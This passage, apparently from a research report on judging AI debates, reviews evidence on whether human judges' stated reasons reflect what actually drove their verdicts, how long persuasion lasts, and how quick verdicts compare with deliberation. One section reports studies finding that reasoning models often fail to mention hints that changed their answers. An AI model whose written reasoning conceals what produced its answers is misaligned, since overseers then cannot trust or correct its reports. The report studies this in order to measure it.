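The second judge distrusts the institute because of its record. If she had written that such institutes always work for the other side, the coders would have added the group label. The third judge's explanation contains no reason once the coders remove its mention of the group.

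Coders can apply labels like these fairly consistently. In the detective study by Liu and colleagues, the two coders also sorted 242 explanations by their main reason, such as physical evidence, a suspect's opportunity or a gut feeling. They again agreed on 80%, but chance would have produced only about 24% agreement, so kappa is about 0.74, compared with roughly 0.2 for mentions of bias. However, the question was optional and a third of the judges skipped it. Judges who don't know why they voted as they did may be the most likely to skip it.

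If only 3% of judges give a group reason for their verdict, group loyalty may be rare, or judges may not want to admit to it or may not know that it influenced them.

### Why a sincere reason may be wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Their answer is right when the real cause happens to be obvious.

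In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also credit things that had no effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect. Both groups were apparently applying the same common-sense theory, so reading the description gave students no special insight into how it had affected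 them.

The experiment closest to a political verdict used interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. Half the students watched him being warm, and half watched him being cold and rigid. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students in the cold group said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. A debate judge could make the same mistake. Paul might find debater A's evidence weak because he dislikes A's political camp, then write that he voted for B because A's evidence was weak. A coder would label that justification "evidence", even though it came from his political dislike.

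People can misremember their earlier opinions too. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing children to racially integrate schools. A student working for the researchers argued against the view that everyone else in a small group held. Most students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and afterwards they recalled always opposing it, although the researchers had warned that they would check. None said that the discussion had changed their position. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking judges whether a debate changed their minds, and need to record judges' opinions before the debate.

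### When self-reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson's results include a partial exception. They showed some students an out-of-focus film, and the poor focus had no detectable effect on their ratings. Most students correctly said it hadn't affected them, though 27% thought it had lowered at least one rating. When the distraction was a power saw outside the room, which also had no effect, 55% wrongly blamed it.

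Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more, since a factor can tip a choice without being its main cause. The researchers also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they report that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

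Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended the reports people give while they are still working on a task, which rely less on memory and guesswork than explanations given afterwards. A debate study could do the same by asking judges to comment after each turn. Having to comment may make judges read more carefully, though, so a comparison group should read the same debate without commenting.

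On Nisbett and Wilson's account, judges should report a cause of their verdict accurately when it is noticeable and they consider it plausible. A new trial result meets both conditions. Judges often don't consider party loyalty a plausible cause of their own verdict, because people readily see bias in the other party but much less in themselves.

### Defending answers they had not given

Choice blindness experiments test explanations more directly. Researchers secretly change a person's answer and then ask why they gave it. The reasons the person gives for the changed answer cannot have caused the original one, which was different.

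Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement said that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then used a concealed slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, so someone who had agreed with a ban now seemed to support monitoring. They asked people to read out and explain their ratings. People noticed slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. People noticed reversals more often when their ratings were stronger, but they still missed almost a third when they had chosen 1 or 9.

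A second study tested whether such changes could affect votes. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed Swedish voters near the end of the 2010 election campaign on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly changed enough answers to place them in the opposite camp. On average, people explained four altered answers and corrected about one. Then 92% accepted a total score that put them on the opposite side. Their voting intentions moved 15.9 millimetres towards that side on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 millimetres among 47 voters whose answers were unchanged.

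The researchers conclude that 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Around half of the people whose votes did not change gave their ideological identity or voting history as the reason for ignoring the score. So people sometimes give group reasons openly, at least when the policy reasons in front of them favor the other side.

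The effect on votes did not replicate in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, and none of those who supported a candidate switched. Many said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions did not cover what they cared about. An online version with 3,106 participants also found no significant effect on votes, with 5% changing their intention after the manipulation and 3.9% without it.

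This could mean that participants kept the same votes out of loyalty even though their policy answers changed. But the participants who said the questions had missed the point may have been right.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people felt less confident about altered answers, even when they did not ask to change them. They call this unconscious detection. But the online program moved every altered answer to a mild position just past the midpoint, and people may simply be less sure of mild views.

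Other experiments suggest that the invented reasons can themselves affect political attitudes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report lasting changes after people defended opinions they had not expressed. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least briefly. Asking judges for a written justification might therefore change their views, so a study that measures opinions again later should include some judges who are not asked for one.

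Choice blindness experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that their reasons for real choices are invented. Researchers could test this on a debate by asking judges who won each point, altering some of the answers, and then asking the judges to explain both the real and the altered ones. If coders could not tell the two sets of explanations apart, the explanations would reveal little about what caused the answers.

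### What judges noticed about manipulated debates

The detective study found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points on average towards the manipulated side. Liu and colleagues then asked the judges whether they had noticed any bias, telling them this meant features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Those who reported some bias also said which side had seemed more biased and what kind of behaviour they had noticed.

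| What judges reported | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed bias in an unaltered debate | 35 of 72 | 48.6% |
| Noticed bias in a manipulated debate | 164 of 297 | 55.2% |
| Named the manipulated side correctly | 88 of 297 | 29.6% |
| Named the technique correctly | 33 of 297 | 11.1% |

Judges reported bias almost as often in debates where the researchers had added none as in debates where they had. The 6.6-point difference is small enough to be chance, so a judge's report of bias is weak evidence that the debate was biased.

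The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulative side picked it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them. But judges answered these questions after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Familiarity with the technique used in the debate made no difference to how often judges followed it.

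The written explanations did not reveal the influence either. Judges who cited physical evidence chose the manipulated side 69% of the time (31 of 45), compared with 62% among all who wrote an explanation for a manipulated debate. One judge found a side more persuasive because it pointed out a suspect's large pockets. The researchers had made that side wordier, which the judge did not mention. Only judges who cited a contradiction in the case seemed to resist the manipulation, and there were just eight of them.

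One judge did give a reason based on identity, though not political identity. This judge could not choose between two porters on the evidence and wrote, "I can identify with porter 3's demeanor. So I'm being biased."

The final question was how much biased reasoning had affected the judge's own decision. Liu and colleagues analyse the answers about noticing, not the answers to this question. But they have released the responses, so other researchers could check whether the judges who admitted to some influence were the ones who followed the manipulated side. Even a perfect match would not show that judges had detected the influence, because they might have inferred it from the verdict they had just given.

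### Written reasoning from LLM judges

An LLM judge can easily explain every verdict, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. LLMs write in sequence, with each part depending on what came before, so reasoning can affect a verdict only if it is written first. When Liu and colleagues screened their debates with six LLMs, the required format put the verdict first and a one-sentence reason last. That sentence therefore played no part in a model's choice, unless the model had reasoned privately beforehand.

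Even when a model reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning can leave out what caused the verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and a hint in an exam question is not a political cue in a debate, but the method would transfer easily. Researchers could add a party label to one copy of a transcript, find the verdicts that change, and count how often the explanation mentions the party.

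Giving judges personas makes their explanations harder to interpret. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) assigned LLMs detailed personas and had them play sceptics whose beliefs another LLM tried to change. A model in such a role could justify a rating as fitting its character's background. That reason might be accurate, since the model was told to play that character, but it would not show how the model judges without a persona.

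Roy measured each belief with five differently worded questions because earlier work had found that LLMs, especially small ones, often answered reworded questions inconsistently. Researchers could check the consistency of judges' explanations in a similar way, by running the same debate many times. If an LLM judge always picks A but cites the trial in some runs and the cost in others, probably neither reason is necessary for the verdict.

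### Predicting what would flip the verdict

Judges' stated reasons are most useful when researchers turn them into predictions. If a judge says the trial in another city decided the verdict, and that is correct, removing the trial from the debate should change the verdict. If the judge was following a party, changing which party proposed the plan should change it. Researchers can make each change and see which prediction holds.

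As with mirrored questions, each version of the debate needs its own group of human judges. Suppose 200 left-leaning people judge the original debate and 140 pick A, including 84 who call the trial decisive and six who cite the party behind the plan. Two more groups of 200 left-leaning judges then read altered versions.

| Version (invented data) | Pick A | Largest fall the stated reasons predict | Actual fall |
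|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | – | – |
| Trial removed | 64% | 42 points | 6 points |
| Republicans propose the plan | 52% | 3 points | 18 points |

The judges cited the trial as their reason, but the party affected their verdicts more. The prediction of a 42-point fall assumes that everyone who cited the trial would have picked B without it. Many may have had another reason that was enough by itself, such as the cost of police time, so a smaller fall doesn't show that they were insincere. Researchers can get a more precise prediction by asking each judge, "Would you have chosen the other side if the trial had not been mentioned?"

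The 18-point fall in the last row is harder to explain by backup reasons, because almost no judges mentioned the party. Some judges may have expected Republicans to fund the plan less generously, so researchers should give the plan the same budget in both versions.

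## Asking judges again after a delay

Judges often can't say what decided their verdict, but researchers can find out whether it lasts by asking for it again a day, a week or a month later. Whether a verdict lasts doesn't reliably show if it was considered or partisan, because people forget good arguments and can stay loyal to a party for life.

### How to collect a second verdict

1. Ask each judge for a view before the debate and for a verdict straight after it.
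2. Wait for a fixed time, such as a month.
3. Choose half of the judges at random to reread the transcript before answering again. The other half answer from memory.
4. Put the same question on the same dates to a control group that never sees the debate.

The judges who reread the debate show whether people reach the same verdict twice from the same material. The judges who answer from memory show how much of the debate they retained. The control group shows how far opinions would have moved anyway.

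The persistence ratio measures how much of the debate's effect is left:

persistence = (later support − support before) ÷ (support straight after − support before)

A ratio of 1 means the whole effect lasted, and 0 means support returned to its starting level. In the invented debate over sending clinicians to emergency calls, suppose all 400 judges answer from memory a month later and another 400 reread the debate.

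| Judges answering from memory (invented data) | Before | Straight after | A month later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 left-leaning | 65% | 70% | 66% | 0.2 |
| 200 right-leaning | 35% | 40% | 37% | 0.4 |
| All 400 | 50% | 55% | 51.5% | 0.3 |
| Partisan gap | 30 points | 30 points | 29 points | |

About 70% of the debate's effect has gone. If support in the control group rose by one point over the month, perhaps because of a news story, the researchers should subtract that point from the later change. This lowers the overall ratio from 0.3 to 0.1.

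A ratio based on a small immediate effect is very imprecise. Suppose that 33 of the 400 judges end the month on side A after starting on the other side, and 27 do the reverse. The net gain of six judges has a margin of error of about 15, so the ratio could be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 1.

### Why a fading verdict need not be partisan

Most of the five-point movement in each group disappeared, but the gap between the parties, which had made researchers suspect partisanship, only narrowed from 30 points to 29.

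Fair-minded judges can also return to their initial view after a delay. Paul starts with odds of 1:2 that clinicians reduce injuries. He gives the trial its full strength of 3 and votes for A. A month later he remembers only that some study favoured clinicians, and he gives that memory a strength of 1.5. His odds are now 0.75:1, a probability of 43%, so he votes for B, although party loyalty played no part in either verdict.

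An identity-driven verdict may last longer than a reasoned one. A judge who voted for A because progressives support the plan will probably still be a progressive next month, and may have heard other progressives praise it by then, so her persistence ratio would be close to 1. To find out whether her vote depended on identity, researchers would still have to change which party the plan is attributed to.

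Researchers could combine the two methods by inserting an identity appeal, a value appeal or a neutral sentence at random, then asking judges for their verdicts again after a month. This would show whether votes won by appeals to identity fade at a different rate from votes won by reasons. Without that comparison, how fast votes fade is not evidence of what caused them.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

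The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a single AI tries to change someone's mind, as in consultancy.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. In the first study, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). When the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months, belief had not changed significantly from its level straight after the conversation. The estimated changes were under one point, with intervals of roughly two points either way.

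About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that they had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate effect. The same check would also be sensible in a debate study, since judges who regret a verdict may be less willing to return.

The exact values need some caution. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, that the paper's screening rules did not match those in its analysis code, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results agree with the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 they posted corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with samples of 748 and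 1,346. The archive's summary still describes an effect that remained after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Changes in policy opinions seem to fade much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK discuss political statements for an average of nine minutes with an AI that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The conversations were initially 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a written message. This implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which about 4 remained after a month.

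A longer follow-up found even less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on ten UK policies. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the researchers contacted about 4,000 participants, and 2,782 rated the policies again.

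| Persuader and topic | Delay | Effect straight after | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | 2 months | 16.8 points | No significant change | About 100% |
| AI on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% |
| AI on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
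| Humans on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

In the 2026 study, researchers also asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and by 14.7 pence compared with the canvassers. When people had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

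It is not clear why changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted and changes in policy opinions did not. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory is a factual claim, and the AI had answered each person's own evidence for it. People also keep hearing about public policy from both sides, which may push their opinions back. AI debates about values and policy are closer to the UK experiments, so it would be unsurprising if much of the change in judges' views faded within a month.

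Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect detectable after months is hard to explain by inattention or by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a reasonable inference, but a lasting effect doesn't show that the persuasion was sound, because a judge may remember a false claim for months. In the same experiments, people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

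The evidence on values themselves is thin. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral ratings were still present two weeks later, in samples of a few dozen people. One group lowered their ratings after talking to the chatbot, and those ratings stayed down. But ratings also fell among comparable people in the control group over the same period, so the difference between the groups must have narrowed, and part of the apparent lasting persuasion would have happened anyway.

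A ratio near 1 can also be less certain than it looks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Of 400 participants, those who had the conversation were 0.187 points ahead of the control group both immediately afterwards and 14 days later, and the paper reports a ratio of 1.02. However, the interval for the difference between the two effects ran from −0.09 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with the effect shrinking or growing by about half.

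### When the effect carries over to a new question

A judge who gives the same answer twice may only be repeating the first answer. Researchers can avoid this by asking a question the debate did not cover.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had participants talk with an AI within days of two events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered conspiracy beliefs about each event by around seven points, and the effect did not clearly differ between Republicans and Democrats. The researchers later asked participants about a different event.

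- Two months after the first study, a gunman was found near Trump. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84).
- About a month after the Kirk study, 872 participants answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about it (−0.46 points, interval −3.30 to 2.37), though general conspiracy beliefs were 3.33 points lower.

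For the second follow-up, the researchers also planned a regression that could detect weaker traces:

later belief = a + b × belief before + c × belief straight after

Suppose two people both start at 80, and after the conversation one is at 60 and the other at 78. If c is 0.5, the model predicts that their 18-point gap will shrink to 9 points by the follow-up. The regression uses the variation in how much people changed, so it is more likely to detect an effect than a comparison of group averages.

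However, the coefficient c doesn't show what caused the change. Anything that altered the second and third answers but not the first would raise it, so Costello and colleagues (2026) call the result only suggestive. This is a serious limitation for AI debate, because a judge who learns from the transcript that her party supports the plan will give a different answer straight after the debate, and perhaps a month later too. Her loyalty will then raise c just as lasting persuasion would.

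*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) shows how misleading repeated questions can be. Across three countries, the benefit of a chatbot had faded after one week. An effect seemed to last in the United States, but it came from people seeing some of the same claims again, which helped every group equally. There was no such effect for new claims.

### Campaign messages and the sleeper effect

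The effects of political persuasion normally fade quickly. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) randomised where and when television advertisements ran in a campaign for governor of Texas, and found strong effects on voters' preferences that disappeared within a week or two. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found an average effect on vote choice of about zero. Effects that appeared well before election day had usually gone by the time people voted. But rapid decay isn't inevitable. Broockman and Kalla (2016) reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

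An effect that keeps a third of its size after a month is quite durable compared with the effects of these campaigns. Viewers of every party forget television advertisements, so few people would blame party loyalty when an advertisement's effect fades. The same reasoning should apply to the 3.5 points that debater A lost over the month.

A message can become more persuasive over time if people first discount it because they distrust its source, then forget the source sooner than the content. This is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, they attributed an article on atomic submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, students moved much further towards an article's view when it was attributed to the trusted source. Four weeks later the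 difference had vanished, because students given the trusted source had drifted back while the others had moved towards the article's view.

Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect, which seems to need particular conditions. In a meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that it was stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message rather than before. A judge reading a debate transcript would usually see the source's name alongside the claim, or work out a debater's politics early on, so the effect may be uncommon there.

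Suppose right-leaning judges discount A's best evidence because it comes from a progressive think tank, and 40% pick A. A month later they remember the evidence but not the think tank, and 44% pick A. If the starting level was 35%, the gain has grown from 5 points to 9, so the persistence ratio is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that something had initially weakened the argument's effect, possibly the judges' politics. It could also mean that the judges had sensibly distrusted an unreliable think tank and later forgot that the evidence came from it.

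Kelman and Hovland (1953) found a way to test whether the source is responsible. Three weeks after students heard a talk, the researchers reminded some of them who had given it, and the original difference in persuasion between trusted and distrusted speakers came back. Just before the second verdict, a debate study could likewise remind half of the judges which party backs the plan. If the partisan gap widens only among those judges, the party label is affecting their answers, either through loyalty or as a clue to reliability.

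### Why a judge might change a verdict

A judge's verdict can change for at least four reasons besides politics, and each needs its own control. Judges who want to appear consistent may repeat their first verdict, which can hide all of these causes.

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | Half of the judges reread the transcript before answering |
| Reflection | New judges read the debate for the first time on the later date |
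| New information | A control group that saw no debate answers on the same dates |
| Ordinary inconsistency | Researchers count how many people in the control group change their answer |
| Wanting to appear consistent | Some judges read the debate but give no verdict until the later date |

Suppose that among the 400 judges who reread the transcript, those on the left pick A 69% of the time and those on the right 40%. These rates nearly match the first group's rates right after the debate, so forgetting would explain most of the decay. If the judges who reread had also fallen to 66% and 37%, forgetting could not explain it.

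Reflection is the hardest to isolate. One way is to compare judges who reread a debate after a month with judges who read it for the first time on that later date. Both groups have the same transcript and have seen the same news, but only the rereaders have had a month to think about the arguments, so reflection may explain a difference in verdicts. The comparison is cleaner if the rereaders gave no verdict the first time, because otherwise some will stick to their earlier one. Even then, they have read the transcript twice, which could also explain a difference.

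New information can change a choice quickly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help and could keep it or take a dollar instead. When they learned that the chatbot had been steering them towards sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. The control group in a debate study accounts for news that reaches everyone, but not for what the debate prompted judges to look up or discuss with others.

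Ordinary inconsistency matters most for judges who are almost undecided. They may pick A on Monday and B on Friday without having thought of anything new. Some of the judges who switched to A right after the debate will be like this and will switch back, so researchers who follow up only the judges who changed their minds will exaggerate how much the debate's effect fades.

By contrast, judges who want to appear consistent keep their first verdicts, which makes the persistence ratio too high. Besides withholding the first verdict from some judges, researchers can ask a related question. Immediately after their 2026 debates, Carro and colleagues tested some people on a different claim from the same scientific topic. Correct answers rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

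### No delayed verdicts in AI debate yet

No AI debate study appears to have asked human judges for their verdict again after a day or more. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. took their last measurements right after the debate. Both studies tested factual claims, so even a follow-up with the same judges would provide little evidence about verdicts on values.

A delay makes almost no difference to an LLM judge, because the model normally keeps no memory of the debate and will judge the transcript the same way next month unless someone has updated it. Asking it again measures only how much its answers vary between runs.

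With human judges, a developer could use the later verdicts to set the training reward. In the invented example, A's reward would fall from 0.55 to 0.515, removing most of its advantage over B. Using later verdicts would discourage debaters from relying on impressions that fade within weeks, but the 29-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning judges would still affect the reward.

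## Comparing quick verdicts with long deliberation

Deliberation gives people new information and a chance to argue with others, which a month's wait alone does not. Researchers can take a sample of debates that judges decided quickly and put the same questions to a separate group, who spend several days reading briefing papers, questioning experts who disagree, and talking with people of other political views. Their final answers are an estimate of their considered judgment, the view a person holds after ample time, information and discussion with people who disagree. If quick verdicts usually match these answers, a developer has some reason to trust the quick verdicts on the other debates.

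Deliberation therefore serves as the standard, since there are no known correct answers. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe the ideal as "full-consideration" attitudes, which people would hold if they had unlimited information and time to reflect. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so a few days of deliberation can only approximate them.

No one appears to have compared quick verdicts on AI debates with verdicts reached after long deliberation. The evidence on long deliberation comes from political science, and the evidence from AI debates covers only short discussions of factual questions.

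### How the comparison works

1. Pick debates at random from those that judges have already decided.
2. Recruit one pool of people and assign them at random to judge quickly or to deliberate. Otherwise the deliberators may simply be people with more free time.
3. Give the deliberators the transcript and the briefing papers, but don't tell them how the quick judges voted.
4. Mix left-leaning and right-leaning people in small discussion groups, and collect the final answers in private.
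5. Compare the two sets of answers, for everyone and for each political group.

In the invented debate over sending clinicians to emergency calls, suppose another 400 people deliberate for a long weekend.

| Judges (invented data) | Quick verdict for A | For A after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 left-leaning | 70% | 72% |
| 200 right-leaning | 40% | 58% |
| All 400 | 55% | 65% |
| Partisan gap | 30 points | 14 points |

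Most right-leaning judges chose B quickly and A after deliberating. Comparing only the overall majorities would miss this, since A wins both times. A won the quick vote because left-leaning judges outvoted right-leaning ones. A mostly right-leaning panel would have quickly chosen B, which is the wrong winner if the deliberated verdict is the standard. The size of the majority also matters if verdicts set a training reward, since A would earn 0.65 instead of 0.55.

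One debate is too little evidence to judge quick verdicts in general. Suppose the researchers compare quick and deliberated verdicts on 20 debates, and the overall majorities match on 17 but the right-leaning majorities match on only 11. If each side wins about half the time, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match on about ten, so the quick verdicts of right-leaning judges would be almost useless for predicting what right-leaning people think after deliberating.

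The flip from 40% to 58% has several possible causes. Political identity may have driven the quick verdicts. The experts may have supplied facts that neither debater mentioned, in which case the fault lay with the debate, not the judges. Or right-leaning people may have given in to the others in the room. A third group that receives only the briefing papers would help show how much the information alone changed people's verdicts.

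Agreement between quick and deliberated verdicts also needs interpreting. Left-leaning judges moved only from 70% to 72%, which could mean that they weighed the arguments properly the first time or that they followed their party both times.

### America in One Room

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has spent decades running deliberative polls, which measure what a random sample of the public thinks before and after it deliberates. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the most relevant one, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met at a hotel in Dallas from Thursday evening to Sunday, and all but three finished. A control group of 844 answered the same questions over the same period without attending.

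Participants rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). For each subject, they met for 90 minutes in moderated groups of about 13, went through the arguments on both sides, and agreed on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. The groups stayed the same all weekend.

Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a position were on their party's side.

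| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
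| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The narrowing was significant on 20 when compared with the control group, whose views barely changed. On some proposals both parties moved in the same direction. Both became more favourable to the trade agreement, with Republican support rising from 23% to 62%. Both became less favourable to savings bonds, and Democratic support fell from 62% to 21%, although the idea was central to one Democratic presidential candidate's campaign.

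Political loyalty alone would not produce changes like these. But the briefing papers did not link any proposal to a party or candidate, so some of the change may have come from hearing the proposals without their usual labels.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to those at the opposite end of the scale on all 26 proposals. Anyone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, so the comparison with equally extreme people in the control group is more informative. The difference between the two groups was also significant on all 26. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a later article on the project in the magazine Persuasion, reports significant depolarisation on all 26 proposals, which is true of those who started at the extremes but not of party members as a whole.

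Participants also came to like the other party more. On a warmth scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Less hostility would give people less reason to defend their own side's answer, but it could equally make them want to agree with their new acquaintances even if they weren't persuaded.

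### Views that reverted and votes that differed

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
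|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The persistence ratio is about 0.28 on immigration and 0.15 on the economy. When the researchers subtracted the changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear. Warmth towards the other party faded in much the same way.

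Fishkin and his co-authors reply that this doesn't undermine deliberation as a way of consulting the public. Its purpose is to learn what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards people forget things and go back to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during a bitter election campaign.

That is a fair defence, and it also applies to AI debate. The scores look the same whether people returned to their earlier views because partisan pressure resumed or because they reconsidered opinions they had formed under the influence of an unusual few days. Their views at the end of the weekend are the better guide to their considered judgment in the first case, and their later views are better in the second.

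Surprisingly, the two groups also differed in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants and 44.6% of the control group said they would vote for Joe Biden, while 31.3% and 40.8% chose Donald Trump. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which people followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and felt more strongly that their opinions were worth hearing. But in their statistical model, the shift in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of a Biden vote by only about 2 points, or 6 among people who began in the moderate middle. Most of the 15-point difference in Biden's support must have other causes, and one is that the two groups differed from the start.

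### Objections to deliberative polls

Before anyone deliberated, the control group was 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score than the participants, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points larger. A weekend in another city may suit some kinds of people better than others, which could explain these differences. Fishkin and his co-authors show that the differences stayed stable from one survey to the next, so they did not arise from people dropping out. The two groups also gave nearly identical answers at the start on whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons. These checks are useful, but stable differences can still account for part of a difference in votes.

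A moderator might steer the discussion. The organisers trained moderators to hide their own views, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Participants may be poor judges of this, for the same reasons that debate judges often cannot say what decided their verdict. Comparing groups that had different moderators would be a stronger check, because the organisers assigned people to groups at random.

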